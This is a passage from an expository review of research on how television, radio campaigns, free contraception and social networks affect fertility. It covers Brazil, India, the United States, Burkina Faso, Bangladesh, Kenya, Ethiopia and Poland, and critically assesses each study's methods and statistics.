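The signal also had a larger effect on women within four years of a heroine's age (0.75 points) than on other women (0.45 points). Some of this difference may be due to the women's own ages, since Globo had little effect on women under 25. But the heroines' ages varied from year to year, so the women's ages are less likely to explain all of it.

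Another test provides only weak evidence that Brazilian novelas mattered more than television as such. SBT, Brazil's second network, started broadcasting in 1980 and relied heavily on Mexican and American programmes. La Ferrara and colleagues found that its arrival had no statistically significant effect on births, but SBT had reached very few places that did not already have Globo. In those few places the estimated reduction was 0.4 points, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points either way, so SBT could have had as large an effect as Globo, or none. La Ferrara and colleagues describe the evidence on content as only suggestive.

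According to The Communication Initiative, TV Globo replied that its portrayal of divorce and small families reflected the trends of the time and did not cause them. The writers may have meant only to reflect those trends, but that doesn't explain why births fell in a particular district when a transmitter reached it. The early heroines were also childless at a time when hardly any viewers were.

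### Cable television in India

Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, used a similar method in rural India. Their survey covered 180 villages between 2001 and 2003, and 21 of them got cable television in that period. In those villages, fertility fell and more girls went to school. Some of the effects were as large as the difference associated with five more years of education for women.

Jensen and Oster also had data on attitudes, which Brazil's census did not record. NBER's *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India* reports that women became less likely to say that wife-beating was acceptable or that they preferred sons to daughters. A weaker preference for sons could plausibly lead couples to have fewer children, since those determined to have a boy may keep trying until they do. Some women may only have learned from television which answers sounded modern to an interviewer,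 but that would not so easily explain the fall in births.

The Indian evidence is less informative about final family size. Births fell mainly because women left longer gaps between them, and a three-year survey can't show whether these women ended up with fewer children or had the same number later. In Brazil, where La Ferrara and colleagues could follow women into their forties, births fell mainly because women stopped having children rather than spacing them further apart.

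### The dispute over "16 and Pregnant"

In 2009 the American channel MTV began broadcasting *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series about pregnant teenagers. Kearney and Levine (2015), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, estimated that the series reduced teenage births by 4.3 per cent. In their working paper (2014), they attributed 24 per cent of the decline in American teenage births during the period to the programme.

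The series reached the whole country at once, so Kearney and Levine could not compare places that had it with places that did not. Instead, they compared television markets where MTV had been popular before the launch with markets where it had not. They used these earlier ratings because the audience for the series itself might depend on local conditions. For example, teenagers in a town with many pregnancies might be especially keen to watch. If births fell faster after the launch where MTV had more viewers, the series was a plausible cause.

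Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2020) re-examined these results in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*. They reproduced every figure in the original article, as Kearney and Levine (2016) noted, but objected that births in the two kinds of market had not been moving in parallel before the programme began. Between about 2007 and 2009, birth rates in places where MTV was popular fell more slowly than elsewhere among black teenagers and faster among Hispanic ones. The estimated effect shrank when they let births respond differently to the recession depending on a market's racial make-up. They also ran placebo tests that assumed the programme had started in an earlier year, and some of these also showed an apparent reduction in births.

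Kearney and Levine (2018), in *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner (2018)*, replied that the trends did look parallel among white teenagers, who accounted for much of the estimated effect. They argued that the extra controls overfitted the data and left too little variation between markets to detect any effect. In their own placebo test, an imaginary launch at the start of 2008 gave a statistically insignificant estimate of −1.3, compared with −3.6 for the real launch.

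This is a weak defence. The placebo estimate has a margin of error of about 3.3 either way, so the test could easily miss a difference in trends large enough to produce most of the supposed effect. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences* (Kahn-Lang and Lang, 2018), an outside assessment of the dispute, warns against treating a failure to find different trends as proof that the trends were the same.

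Kearney and Levine's best evidence comes from an earlier draft of the critique, in which each market's births could follow their own curve. The real launch still appeared to reduce births there, and no imaginary launch did so in any test window beginning in 2000 or later. But among the eighteen imaginary launches they reproduce, one with an earlier window seemed to reduce births by more than the real programme did, and another seemed to raise births by more than the real programme reduced them. One or two false alarms among so many overlapping tests could be chance, but they still make an estimate of this size hard to trust.

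Kahn-Lang and Lang raise a more basic problem. Kearney and Levine's method assumes that, without the programme, births would have fallen by the same percentage everywhere. With a 10 per cent fall, a market with 45 births per 1,000 teenagers would lose 4.5 and one with 30 would lose 3. If both would really have lost 3, the method would show an effect where there was none, or hide a real one. Choosing between equal percentage falls and equal absolute falls requires a theory of why teenage births were falling.

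The 4.3 per cent estimate is therefore possible but unproven. The Brazilian study has a stronger design because areas received Globo on many different dates, but it too depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the signal. Researchers could not randomly choose which places received the broadcasts in either country, although they did so for a radio campaign in Burkina Faso.

### What viewers may have learned

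Television could have taught people how to avoid pregnancy. This is plausible in America, where Kearney and Levine found that *16 and Pregnant* was associated with more internet searches and tweets about contraception and abortion. Some viewers wrote that the programme made them want to take birth control. But Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner report in *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant* that the association disappears or reverses once the analysis includes periods without new episodes. Even if the programme reduced teenage births, it may mostly have made teenagers more careful to avoid pregnancies they already did not want. The explanation fits Brazil poorly, because the novelas gave no practical advice about avoiding pregnancy.

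The novelas may have supplied another kind of information, about city life and what money could buy. A cost-benefit theorist can argue that viewers saw new uses for their time and income and decided that another child was too expensive. The larger effect after stories of social success fits this explanation, but it also fits viewers imitating women they admired. The Brazilian data can't distinguish between these explanations.

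Viewers may also have spent their evenings watching television, which left less time for sex. That would explain why births fell as soon as the signal arrived, but not why the effect depended on the plot or the heroine's age. We would also expect births to fall among young couples. The weak SBT result can't rule out less sex as part of the explanation.

Television may also have changed viewers' idea of a normal family. La Ferrara and colleagues describe a focus group from the early 1990s in which middle- and lower-class women used photographs and drawings to portray television families and ordinary families. The television families were small, rich and happy, while the ordinary families were poor and unhappy and had more children. These women evidently did not think the families on screen were typical. If they copied those families out of envy, that would be closer to prestige bias than to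 a mistake about how many children most people had. But years of watching contented women with one child or none could have made a small family seem more respectable.

It is unclear whether Brazilian viewers came to want fewer children or felt freer to act on an existing wish. The effect was strongest among women in their late thirties and early forties, many of whom already had several children and may have long wanted to stop. Female sterilisation and the pill became common in the same period, so more of them had the means to do so. Like the French and English birth registers, the census did not record how many children women had hoped for.

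## Two randomised trials in Burkina Faso: free contraceptives and a radio campaign

In two trials in Burkina Faso, a West African country where women have nearly five children on average, researchers assigned people and places at random and asked women how many children they wanted. The Brazilian television study did neither. One team gave women free contraceptives. Another put a family-planning campaign on the radio in some areas and gave radios to some of the women who had none.

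Governments and aid agencies often assume that West African families are large because couples cannot get or afford contraception. They point to women with an "unmet need", who do not want a child in the next two years but use no modern contraception. In the first trial, 38 per cent of the women had an unmet need. But most couples may have large families because they want them.

### Free contraceptives for three years

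Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues (2025), in *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility*, tested whether the cost of contraception was keeping births high in 14,545 rural households. Their 2024 working paper of the same title describes the design. The team selected 100 public health centres and five villages around each. At 50 randomly chosen centres, women from these villages could use vouchers that covered the full cost of contraception, including check-ups and the removal of implants. At the other 50, the vouchers gave only 10 per cent off. The team expected such a small discount to have little effect, but it let them count voucher use in both groups.

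The women were married, aged 17 to 35, and not knowingly pregnant when the trial began in spring 2018. The most common method, an implant, cost about five dollars to insert and four to remove. Half the country's rural population lived on 250 dollars a year or less. Before the trial, 41 per cent of the women said they could not afford contraception if they ever wanted it.

Over the next three years, 62 per cent of the women with the discount had a baby. The share was 1.7 percentage points lower among women with free contraception, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 53 per cent of each group used modern contraception at some point. Women were somewhat more likely to redeem a free voucher than a discount voucher (17 per cent against 14), but most of those who redeemed a free one would apparently have used contraception anyway.

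Contraceptive use rose by less than one percentage point among women who had said they could not afford contraception, the group to whom free vouchers should have mattered most. Births in this group were 2.5 percentage points lower with the free voucher, a difference that could again be due to chance.

### How much the null result rules out

A trial can find no effect because there is none or because the trial is too small to detect it. Dupas and colleagues say they "can reject even modest effects". Their 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a 4.1 percentage point fall to a 0.7 point rise in the share of women who gave birth. The largest fall in that range is a reduction of about a fifteenth, which would come to roughly 0.4 fewer children per woman over 30 fertile years.

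This makes the trial look a little more precise than it was. A voucher could not prevent a birth in the first nine months, and about 20 per cent of the women gave birth in that time, many of whom were pregnant at the first interview without knowing it. The vouchers could have affected only the other 42 of the 62 percentage points, and a fall of 4.1 points would be about a tenth of those. So the trial rules out a large effect on births, but the vouchers could still have reduced the births they were able to prevent by 5 or even 9 per cent.

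The result for contraceptive use is more convincing. Use differed by no more than about three points between the groups, and free contraceptives can hardly lower births unless more women use contraception. Among women who received the free voucher and took part in none of the team's other activities, births were 3.6 points lower, which is close to statistical significance. But their contraceptive use had barely risen, so the difference is more likely due to chance than to the voucher.

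Evidence from other countries is consistent with this. *Contraceptive Access and Fertility* describes a trial in Lusaka, Zambia, in which vouchers for free long-acting contraception increased use but did not reduce births. According to Dupas and colleagues, a scheme in Ethiopia that supplied contraceptives on credit had no significant effect on fertility either. Programmes in Bangladesh, Ghana and Malawi did reduce fertility, but they combined contraceptives with education and counselling, so the contraceptives alone may not explain the reduction.

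Burkina Faso began to make contraception free nationwide in 2020. *Free but declining* (Offosse, Namalela and colleagues, 2026) describes the decline in uptake as a paradox. But jihadist violence was disrupting much of the country at the time, so the national trend is weaker evidence about the effect of price than the trial is.

### Debates, a film and child deaths

Couples might have ignored free contraception because they misjudged their neighbours' opinions or their children's chances of survival. Dupas and colleagues tried to correct both mistakes.

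The organisers held public debates in 200 of the villages. Teams of men and women of different ages argued for and against large families, the authority of custom, and modern contraception. In another 100 villages, people watched a half-hour film in which actors made similar arguments. The audience then voted in secret, with separate ballot boxes for men and women and for older and younger people, and the organisers announced the results. On average, about 95 people came to each meeting, roughly a quarter of the village.

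The votes could have exposed a rule that most people privately rejected, as the Bradlaugh trial may have done in England. But three years later, the meetings had not changed the women's own views or their beliefs about what others thought. The meetings also had no effect on births or contraceptive use, with or without free vouchers.

The women may have had few mistaken beliefs about family size to correct. Before the trial, 87 per cent already agreed that times were changing and that there was no social norm on how many children to have. Contraception was more contentious, since 65 per cent thought their community disapproved of couples who used it to delay a first birth. A single meeting is a weak test of whether people can learn a new norm, and in every debate one team had to argue that modern contraception was a danger to the family.

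The team also told some households how far child mortality had fallen. Many demographers believe that parents who expect to lose children have extra ones as insurance. On average, the women thought 20 in every 100 children would die before age five, but the true figure was about 10 or 11. Interviewers showed them charts comparing child deaths in their mothers' generation and their own. Nearly everyone said they understood the charts, and half said the information was new.

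Three years later, their estimates were no more accurate than other people's. Because the parents did not come to expect more of their children to live, this part of the trial can't show whether that expectation would lead parents to have fewer children. More than a quarter of the women had lost a child, and their own experience may have influenced their estimates more than the chart did.

### Why the women wanted six children

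On average, the women wanted six children and the men nine. Dupas and colleagues conclude that fertility is high mainly because couples want large families, and that they want them mainly because of "deep economic factors". They quote a common saying, "The rich have money, the poor have children." Most people have no pension and little insurance. 81 per cent of women and 74 per cent of men said they could not cope in old age without their children's support.

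Men expected only one in five of their children to send home enough money to support them. If each child independently had a one-in-five chance of doing so, a couple with two children would have a 36 per cent chance of being supported by at least one of them, and a couple with six would have a 74 per cent chance. Having many children could therefore be a sensible way to provide for old age. For this reason, Dupas and colleagues expect economic development and a better social safety net to reduce births more than family planning would.

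This economic explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it. The team changed the price of contraception and gave people information, but did not change anyone's wages or pension. They turned to the economic explanation after the others failed, and what people told interviewers gives it some support, though some answers fit it less well. When women were asked what would happen if they had one child fewer than they wanted, only 17 per cent said they would lack help around the house and 13 per cent said they would lack help in the fields. The wish for six children may also be partly a norm the women learned growing up, and the trial cannot separate that from economic need.

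### A campaign on eight radio stations

*Mass Media and Contraception Use* (Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen, 2026) reports the second trial, which began two years before the first. The trial involved 16 local radio stations whose broadcasting areas barely overlapped. The team paired stations in areas with similar levels of contraceptive use and randomly chose one from each pair to carry the campaign.

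From June 2016 to December 2018, those eight stations broadcast ten 90-second spots a day and three hour-long phone-in programmes a week. The programmes explained the available methods, addressed fears about side effects and told stories about people deciding what to do. They filled about 17 per cent of peak listening time. The other eight stations kept their usual schedules, which included 31 hours a year on family planning, compared with the campaign's 195. Murray works for Development Media International, which ran the campaign, but she did not handle or analyse the data directly.

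The team also randomly picked half of the women whose households had no radio to receive a solar-powered one. This let them separate the effect of the campaign from the effect of having a radio. At the end of the trial, about 33 per cent of the women not picked for a radio were using modern contraception, whether or not their local station carried the campaign. Among the women picked to receive one, use was about 38 per cent in campaign areas and 28 per cent elsewhere. A radio raised contraceptive use by 5.3 percentage points where the local station carried the campaign and lowered it by 4.6 points where the station carried only its usual programmes.

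Among all the women surveyed, including those who already had radios, contraceptive use was 5.1 points higher in campaign areas than the 29.5 per cent elsewhere. *The Media or the Message?* (Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen, 2021) gave slightly larger estimates from the same trial: a rise of 5.9 points across campaign areas, a rise of 5.8 points from a radio with the campaign, and a fall of 5.2 points from a radio without it. The 2026 version, which adjusts differently for women's backgrounds, is still a working paper.

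### Sixteen stations are a small sample

The survey covered about 7,500 women, but the campaign comparison depended on just eight random choices, one for each pair of stations. If one campaign area happened to get an unusually good nurse, hundreds of women there might start using contraception for a reason unrelated to the radio, and interviewing hundreds more would not solve the problem.

Glennerster and colleagues allowed for this with a method called the wild bootstrap. They assumed that the campaign had no effect and calculated the difference between each woman's contraceptive use and what her background would predict. They then created artificial data by randomly keeping or reversing these differences for all the women in an area together, and measured the apparent effect of the campaign. Over 2,000 rounds, chance alone produced a result for contraceptive use as strong as the real one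 about 1 per cent of the time. In the 2021 version, the figure was nearly 5 per cent.

Two other pieces of evidence make the result more credible. The lottery for radios allowed a comparison of women within the same areas, which did not depend on having many stations. Health centres in campaign areas also recorded giving out 11 per cent more contraceptive injections and 21 per cent more packets of pills, although the figure for pills is imprecise. These records make it less likely that women who had heard two years of praise for contraception were just telling interviewers what they seemed to want to hear.

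The evidence on births is much weaker. In the year before the final survey, 15.9 per cent of women in campaign areas gave birth, compared with 17.4 per cent elsewhere. This is a relative reduction of 9 per cent. If the campaign had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time. The team had not named births in advance as a trial outcome because they expected too few to detect a change.

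The 2021 abstract reported a 10 per cent fall in births, but this applied only to women aged 29 to 49, whom the team had not planned to examine separately. For all women, that version estimated a reduction of 1.3 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a result that strong 38 per cent of the time. The estimate has since grown only to 1.5 points, so the result now looks stronger mainly because of new statistical adjustments. The campaign may well have reduced births, but the trial does not establish that it did.

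### Changed beliefs and changed preferences

To find out why contraceptive use rose, the team asked about beliefs, such as whether contraception makes women sterile, and about preferences, such as how many children a woman would ideally like. Before analysing the results, it grouped the questions by subject and combined the answers in each group into a single score. This made it harder to build an explanation afterwards on one striking answer.

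Beliefs about the side effects of contraception clearly changed. In campaign areas, 17 per cent of women thought modern contraception could cause sterility, compared with 26 per cent elsewhere. The shares who thought it could cause sickness were 30 and 38 per cent. But women in the two sets of areas did not differ significantly in how many children they wanted or how far apart they wanted to have them.

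The differences in how women responded also suggest that the campaign mainly helped people do what they already wanted. Among women who had an unmet need for contraception before the campaign, 33 per cent were using it at the end in campaign areas, compared with 27 per cent elsewhere. Women with no unmet need did not respond to the campaign. The largest effect was among women who already used contraception when the trial began, many of whom would otherwise have stopped. Some of them may have needed only a reminder, rather than a new belief or preference.

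In campaign areas, 62 per cent of women agreed that women should control how many children they have, compared with 55 per cent elsewhere. This result does not fit neatly into either category, because the view is not a belief about side effects and a woman can hold it and still want eight children. It resembles the sense of permission that English couples may have found in their newspapers in 1877. Whether a new sense of what is allowed counts as a new goal depends partly on definition, but in Burkina Faso it did not come with a wish for a smaller family.

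### Why an ordinary radio lowered contraceptive use

The fall in contraceptive use among women who received a radio without the campaign was a surprise. Modernisation theory, an influential account of how traditional societies change, holds that mass media reduce fertility by showing people other ways to live. These women heard more about the wider world, but they learned nothing new about contraception and wanted as many children as before.

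Glennerster and colleagues suspect that the radio put women under pressure to conform. Debates and phone-ins filled about 17 per cent of peak listening time on these stations, men presented most of the peak-time programmes, and station managers recalled callers who condemned family planning. About two thirds of the women in these areas did not use contraception, so a listener who conformed would give it up. Use fell most, by 8.7 points, among women with an unmet need, whose wishes differed most from what their neighbours did. The same pressure could have had the opposite effect in Brazil, where television introduced rural viewers to a national audience with smaller families.

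If this is right, it is a clear case of social influence, but the team did not observe the pressure directly. Husbands could listen to the radios too, and some may have become more opposed to contraception.

The estimate is also surprisingly large. The gift raised the share of women with their own radio from 4 to 60 per cent, and women's average listening time by about an hour a week. If only the women who gained their own radio responded, their contraceptive use must have fallen by about eight points. A result this strong would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time, so the finding needs to be replicated elsewhere before anyone relies on it.

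### How both results can be true

Free contraception helps a woman who wants to use it, trusts it and can't pay. The radio campaign could also help a woman who wanted contraception but was afraid of it. About 30 per cent of the women in the voucher trial thought modern contraception was dangerous or caused sterility, and a lower price would not reassure them. The radio team surveyed only villages within five kilometres of a health centre, and few of the clinics ran out of supplies, so women who lost their fear could get contraceptives.

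The voucher trial gives little support to the idea that free contraception works once people have the right information. Free vouchers had no detectable effect even among women who did not think contraception was harmful. Development Media International also took its campaign nationwide in January 2019, less than a year into the voucher trial, so many women in both groups probably heard it, yet the vouchers still had no detectable effect. For most of these women, price does not seem to have been an obstacle, even when they were not afraid of contraception.

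The village meetings lasted one day and presented both sides, while the radio campaign repeated specific corrections for two and a half years, so it is not surprising that only the campaign changed beliefs.

The estimates for births are also compatible. The radio campaign's estimated 9 per cent reduction in births is uncertain, and the voucher trial could have missed an effect that small. Glennerster and colleagues calculate that the rise in contraceptive use they found would normally go with a fall in the total fertility rate from 4.8 to 4.4. Even after such a fall, women in campaign areas would still have more than four children on average.

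### The three accounts

Free contraception did not reduce births, although it should have according to the simplest version of the fixed-drives account, which relies on the sex drive alone. But the voucher trial tested the effect of lowering the price of contraceptives, not of introducing them, since nearly half the women in it had already used a modern method. A defender of the account can also reasonably reply that people inherit a desire for children, or that a large family still brings status in rural Burkina Faso. If either reply is right, though, contraceptives alone are not enough to reduce births, and something else must first make people want fewer children.

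The cost-benefit account fits both trials more easily. A woman who wrongly thinks an injection will make her sterile overestimates its harms, and she may change her mind when she learns the truth. Couples who depend on their children in old age have a good reason to want six. But neither trial changed the costs or returns of raising children, so neither tested the account's main claim.

Neither trial directly supports the learned-goals account, because neither team taught people to want smaller families. But this is not strong evidence against the account, since the campaign was mainly about how to control births and whether doing so was safe, and the debates were brief and balanced. A fairer test would expose people for years to admired families with one or two children, as the Brazilian novelas did, and ask them before and after how many children they wanted. It might also need to follow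 children as they grow up. Dupas and colleagues acknowledge that people who grow up with free contraception may come to see it differently, which a three-year trial of married women could not detect.

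## Who copies whom: villages and networks in Bangladesh, Kenya, Ethiopia and Poland

In the Burkina Faso trials, outsiders gave women contraceptives or information. But people learn much of what they know about family life from friends and relatives, whom researchers can hardly assign at random. Researchers can usually only observe whether women who know each other behave alike, and then try to work out why.

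Suppose a woman and her three closest friends all use contraception. She may have learned from their example, but there are other possible explanations. She may have chosen friends like herself, ambitious and well-educated women who would have used it anyway. Or all four may live beside the same clinic and never have discussed the subject.

In 1993 the economist Charles Manski called a version of this difficulty the reflection problem. A group's average behaviour is made up of what its members do, so member and group move together, like a person and a mirror image. Someone who sees only the movements can't tell which one leads. Knowing who went first helps, but it isn't always enough. If a clinic improves steadily for several years, a woman's neighbours might start using contraception one year and she might start the next, even if nobody copied anybody.

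### Hindu and Muslim women in the same villages

In the Matlab area of rural Bangladesh, social customs made it possible to avoid part of this problem. Munshi and Myaux (2006), in *Social norms and the fertility transition*, studied 70 villages there. From 1978, a health project sent workers to every household once a fortnight with free contraceptives. Contraceptive use still rose slowly, from 40 per cent in 1983 to 63 per cent in 1993, while the total fertility rate fell from 4.5 to 2.9.

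Under purdah, the custom of secluding women, young wives rarely left their homesteads except to visit relatives. Hindus made up 18 per cent of the population and never intermarried with Muslims, so women of the two religions almost never mixed. But they spoke the same language, and the same health worker visited them. If women influenced each other, a Muslim woman should have responded to other Muslims in her village and ignored the Hindus. If everyone was responding to a better health worker or a bad harvest, her Hindu neighbours' behaviour should have predicted hers too.

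Munshi and Myaux had six-monthly records of contraceptive use. When use among a village's Muslims was 10 percentage points higher, a Muslim woman was 2.2 points more likely to be using contraception six months later, after allowing for whether she was already using it. For Hindus the figure was 1.6 points. A similar rise in the other religious group made a difference of less than 0.1 points, which could easily be due to chance. But when they grouped the women in each village by age or education instead, women in one group responded to women in the other.

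Women don't choose their religion to suit their views on contraception, so women choosing like-minded friends is an unlikely explanation. Shared circumstances are harder to rule out. Fishermen headed 26 per cent of Hindu households and fewer than 2 per cent of Muslim ones, so a bad fishing season would have affected mainly Hindus. Villagers also tended to follow their local religious leader's view of contraception. If an imam dropped his objections, many Muslim women might have started using contraception without copying one another. They would still have been responding to a change in a social rule, but the change would have come from the imam, not their friends.

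### Copying without a change of wishes

Early users of contraception in Matlab faced ridicule and hostility, and some villagers called the health workers devils. Munshi and Myaux explain the slow rise in use with a model in which women fear such censure, but nobody's wishes change. Some women, whom they call reformists, would benefit from contraception. But non-users censure the users they meet, which hurts the users and gains the non-users some standing.

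Suppose a reformist gains 3 from using contraception, loses 5 if she is censured for it, and gains 1 if she censures a user. If half the women she might meet are users, she can expect 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 from using contraception. She can expect the same from not using it, since she has a one-in-two chance of meeting a user to censure. Contraception is worth using only if more than half the women she might meet use it. In general, the share of users must exceed (*l* − *b*)/(*l* − *g*), where *b* is the gain from contraception, *l* the loss from being censured and *g* the gain from censuring others.

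Before contraceptives arrived, everyone behaved alike, so no one knew how many reformists there were. Women could find out only gradually, through repeated encounters. This would explain why contraceptive use rose slowly and why similar villages ended up with different levels of use. In Matlab, a village's rank in contraceptive use in 1978 barely predicted its rank in 1993.

In the model, contraception can spread from woman to woman even though each wants the same number of children as before, so its spread alone isn't enough evidence that women learned to want smaller families. Munshi and Myaux accept that a change in a group's preferences could also explain their results. They assume fixed preferences because economists usually do, and their data don't test the assumption.

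### Dense and sparse networks in Kenya

The structure of a woman's social circle may help show whether her friends inform her or pressure her. If her friends all know each other, they have probably heard the same stories, so a second contraceptive user among them tells her little that is new. But they can disapprove of her together. Friends who don't know each other bring more varied information and find it harder to enforce a rule.

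Hans-Peter Kohler, Jere Behrman and Susan Watkins applied this idea to Kenya in *The Density of Social Networks and Fertility Decisions* (2001). They examined whether the effect of having contraceptive users in a woman's network depended on how many of its members knew each other. They concluded that networks influenced women mainly through learning in areas with a lot of market activity, and mainly through social pressure in areas with little. Alvergne and Stevens cite their work as evidence that people other than parents gain influence over contraceptive choices as a society modernises.

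Network density is a clever clue, but women partly choose their networks. A trader who wants to hear new ideas may seek out friends from several villages, and she might have tried contraception even without those friends.

### Early users in Ethiopia

Alvergne, Gibson and colleagues (2011), in *Social Transmission and the Spread of Modern Contraception in Rural Ethiopia*, traced the use of modern contraception in four farming and herding villages almost from its arrival. They asked 936 women when they had first used a modern method. Fewer than 1 per cent had done so before 1998, and about 19 per cent had by 2008.

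Earlier researchers had often asked women whom they talked to about family planning. A woman who has already decided to take the pill is likely to consult someone who takes it, so this method can exaggerate the influence of friends. Alvergne and colleagues instead asked women and their husbands to name their best friends. They then tested whether a woman was more likely to start using contraception in a given year if more of her friends, or more of the wives of her husband's friends, had started earlier.

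Friends' contraceptive use added almost nothing to the predictions. A woman's popularity and her friends' wealth and education also added almost nothing, so there was no sign of prestige bias. The villages had no jobs outside farming, so a woman with a small family had little chance to become visibly successful.

A woman's own circumstances and her religion were better predictors. Alvergne and colleagues measured these effects in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Each additional living child raised a woman's odds of starting contraception in a given year by about 43 per cent, and having been to school roughly doubled them. The odds for Orthodox Christians were about a fifth of those for Muslims. This religious difference may well be social too, but Muslims and Christians lived side by side in only one of the villages.

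About 86 per cent of new users had no friend who had used contraception before them. This is weaker evidence against copying than it looks, because so few women had used contraception. When one woman in twenty has used it, a woman with three friends has an 86 per cent chance that none of them has. Even if having such a friend doubled a woman's chance of starting, three quarters of new users would still have had no such friend. The year-by-year analysis is better evidence about copying.

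Friends seemed to matter more to women who already had many children. A mother of six who wants no more children may have more use for a friend's experience than a new bride does. The study could also have missed some influence, because about half the friends women named were in-laws, some of them mothers-in-law, and a woman may prefer not to discuss contraception with her mother-in-law.

### Natural and artificial methods in Poland

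Friends and relatives resembled each other much more in rural southern Poland, where the transition was further along. *Social network- and community-level influences on contraceptive use* (Colleran and Mace, 2015) analysed interviews with 1,972 women in 22 communities where families were leaving small farms for paid work. Women there averaged 3.8 children, far more than Polish women in general.

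Almost all the women were practising Catholics. The Church discourages artificial contraceptives, but its compulsory marriage courses cover natural methods, which rely on tracking the fertile days of the month. Sixty-three per cent of the women had used some method of contraception, and 28 per cent had used an artificial one.

Among women aged 45 and over, those who had used any contraceptive method had 3.6 children on average, compared with 4.0 for those who had used none. Users of artificial methods did not have significantly fewer children than other women, though only 74 women in this age group had used them. Births had fallen mainly through natural methods, so a study that counted only modern contraceptives would have missed most of the change. French couples had similarly relied on withdrawal.

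Women with more schooling were more likely to have used some method of birth control, and so were women whose neighbours had more schooling, whatever their own education. Neither group was more likely to have used an artificial method. Women with devout neighbours were about as likely as others to have used some method, but less likely to have used an artificial one, even if they were not especially devout themselves. Their neighbours' religion apparently influenced how they limited births more than whether they did so.

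The behaviour of a woman's female friends and relatives predicted both choices. A woman whose sister had used contraception had 88 per cent higher odds of having used it herself, which would raise a 60 per cent chance to about 74 per cent. Her mother's use made no detectable difference. Colleran and Mace suggest this may be because mothers' experience was out of date. The lack of a link with mothers also makes it less likely that sisters behaved alike only because of their upbringing, since mothers and daughters should then have resembled each other too.

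Women with more contraceptive users among their friends were generally more likely to use contraception themselves. Colleran and Mace describe the increase as broadly linear, which would suggest that women copied a behaviour in proportion to how common it was. However, the estimates for use of any contraceptive method are too erratic to show this. A woman's odds of using contraception were 1.7 times as high with one user among her friends as with none, 3.1 times with two, 2.5 with three, 1.8 with four and 15 with five. The plausible range for the last figure is 2.7 to 85.

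A more serious limitation is that the interviews recorded whether a woman had ever used contraception, and the analysis did not establish who started first. Colleran and Mace acknowledge that they can't tell whether women influenced each other or similar women clustered together. Their results still held when they allowed for the education of a woman's friends, so equal education was probably not the only reason she and her friends were alike.

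Colleran's idea that each phase of a decline may have its own causes would explain why friends seemed to matter a lot in Poland but little in Ethiopia. But part of the contrast may come from the reflection problem, because the researchers in Ethiopia knew who had started first and those in Poland did not. The Bangladeshi study is better evidence that influence grows later in a decline, because Munshi and Myaux knew the order of events and found an effect midway through the transition.

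### Fewer children, with more spent on each

People may also copy their neighbours because they have good economic reasons to do the same. The cost-benefit account is strongest on the quantity–quality trade-off, which economists have modelled formally since a 1973 paper by Gary Becker and Gregg Lewis.

Suppose a year of school costs 100 dollars. Schooling another child costs 400 dollars for parents who give each child four years, but 1,000 dollars for parents who give each child ten. An extra year for every child costs 500 dollars in a family of five children, but only 200 in a family of two. More schooling therefore gives parents a reason to have fewer children, which in turn makes schooling more affordable. As a result, a modest rise in the benefits of schooling can lead to a large fall in births.

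Gobbi and colleagues describe several cases in which costs or benefits changed. Fertility fell by about 20 per cent in the United States in the 1910s when schooling began to pay better. Pension reforms in Namibia and Brazil in the 1990s made parents less dependent on their children in old age and reduced fertility by about 1 to 1.3 children. The voucher trial in Burkina Faso did not test this kind of change. The effect of the pension reforms is several times the 0.2 children that Brazilian television may account for.

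In Burkina Faso, money from migrants reduced fertility in their home communities by about half a child. Gobbi and colleagues attribute this to families depending less on subsistence farming, and therefore less on their children's labour. But migrants may also have sent home new ideas, as they may have in nineteenth-century France.

### Two comparisons with opposite winners

In *A model comparison approach shows stronger support for economic models of fertility decline* (2013), Shenk, Towner and colleagues compared three kinds of explanation for fertility decline in Bangladesh: the risk of death, the costs and benefits of investing in oneself and one's children, and the cultural transmission of norms. The team interviewed 799 women who had been married for at least five years, according to Phys.org's *Study on human fertility models find those based on economics the most reliable* (2013).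 Model comparison generally ranks an explanation higher if it fits the data well with few variables, so adding many weak causes doesn't automatically improve its ranking.

Shenk and colleagues found that economic models best explained both how many children women had and how many survived. This is the most direct support for the cost-benefit account in any of the village studies, but it doesn't rule out a role for culture. They also found that the different kinds of explanation worked together, and Shenk described them as interwoven, according to Medical Xpress (2013).

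Colleran and Mace used a similar method in Poland and found that the contraceptive use of a woman's friends and relatives predicted her own much better than economic variables did. Their result may differ from that of Shenk and colleagues partly because they were explaining contraceptive use rather than number of children. The reflection problem also gives friends' contraceptive use an advantage as a predictor, because anything that leads a whole circle of women to use contraception will make friends look influential. Norms are at a disadvantage in most surveys because a family's land and wages are easier to record than whom a woman admires, so these comparisons may partly reflect which variables the researchers measured best.

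Varas Enríquez, McKerracher and Montalva Rivera (2022), in *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, reason that if careers and education drive the decline in fertility, better-off women should start late, have their children close together and stop early. If prestigious women are spreading a new norm, they should start late but leave long gaps. Among 6,802 Chilean women born in the 1960s, the better-off started later, left shorter gaps and stopped sooner. This fits the economic explanation better, but the test is weak, because people could just as easily copy a family with two children born close together.

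Economic conditions explain which countries have low fertility much better than they explain where it has fallen most. In 2010, income and education each accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in fertility between countries, according to Gobbi and colleagues. But changes in income, education or mortality each explained at most 7 per cent of the variation in how far fertility had fallen over the preceding decades. This suggests that something besides general economic progress determines when families become smaller. It doesn't refute the cost-benefit account, because national income is a crude measure of what another child costs a family.

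### Why both sides can claim education

Education is associated with lower fertility in most of these studies, but almost every account predicts this. On the cost-benefit account, an educated woman has more earnings to lose by staying at home with a child. Shenk, who takes the economic view, told Naimul Haq of SciDev.Net that parents who see educational opportunities and jobs for their children are likely to invest in fewer children.

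But a schoolgirl also spends years with teachers and classmates who may have different ideas about what a woman should do with her life. She learns to read well enough to understand a leaflet about contraception, and may later be more confident arguing with her husband. The same statistical result for schooling can therefore reflect wages, information or a new ambition.

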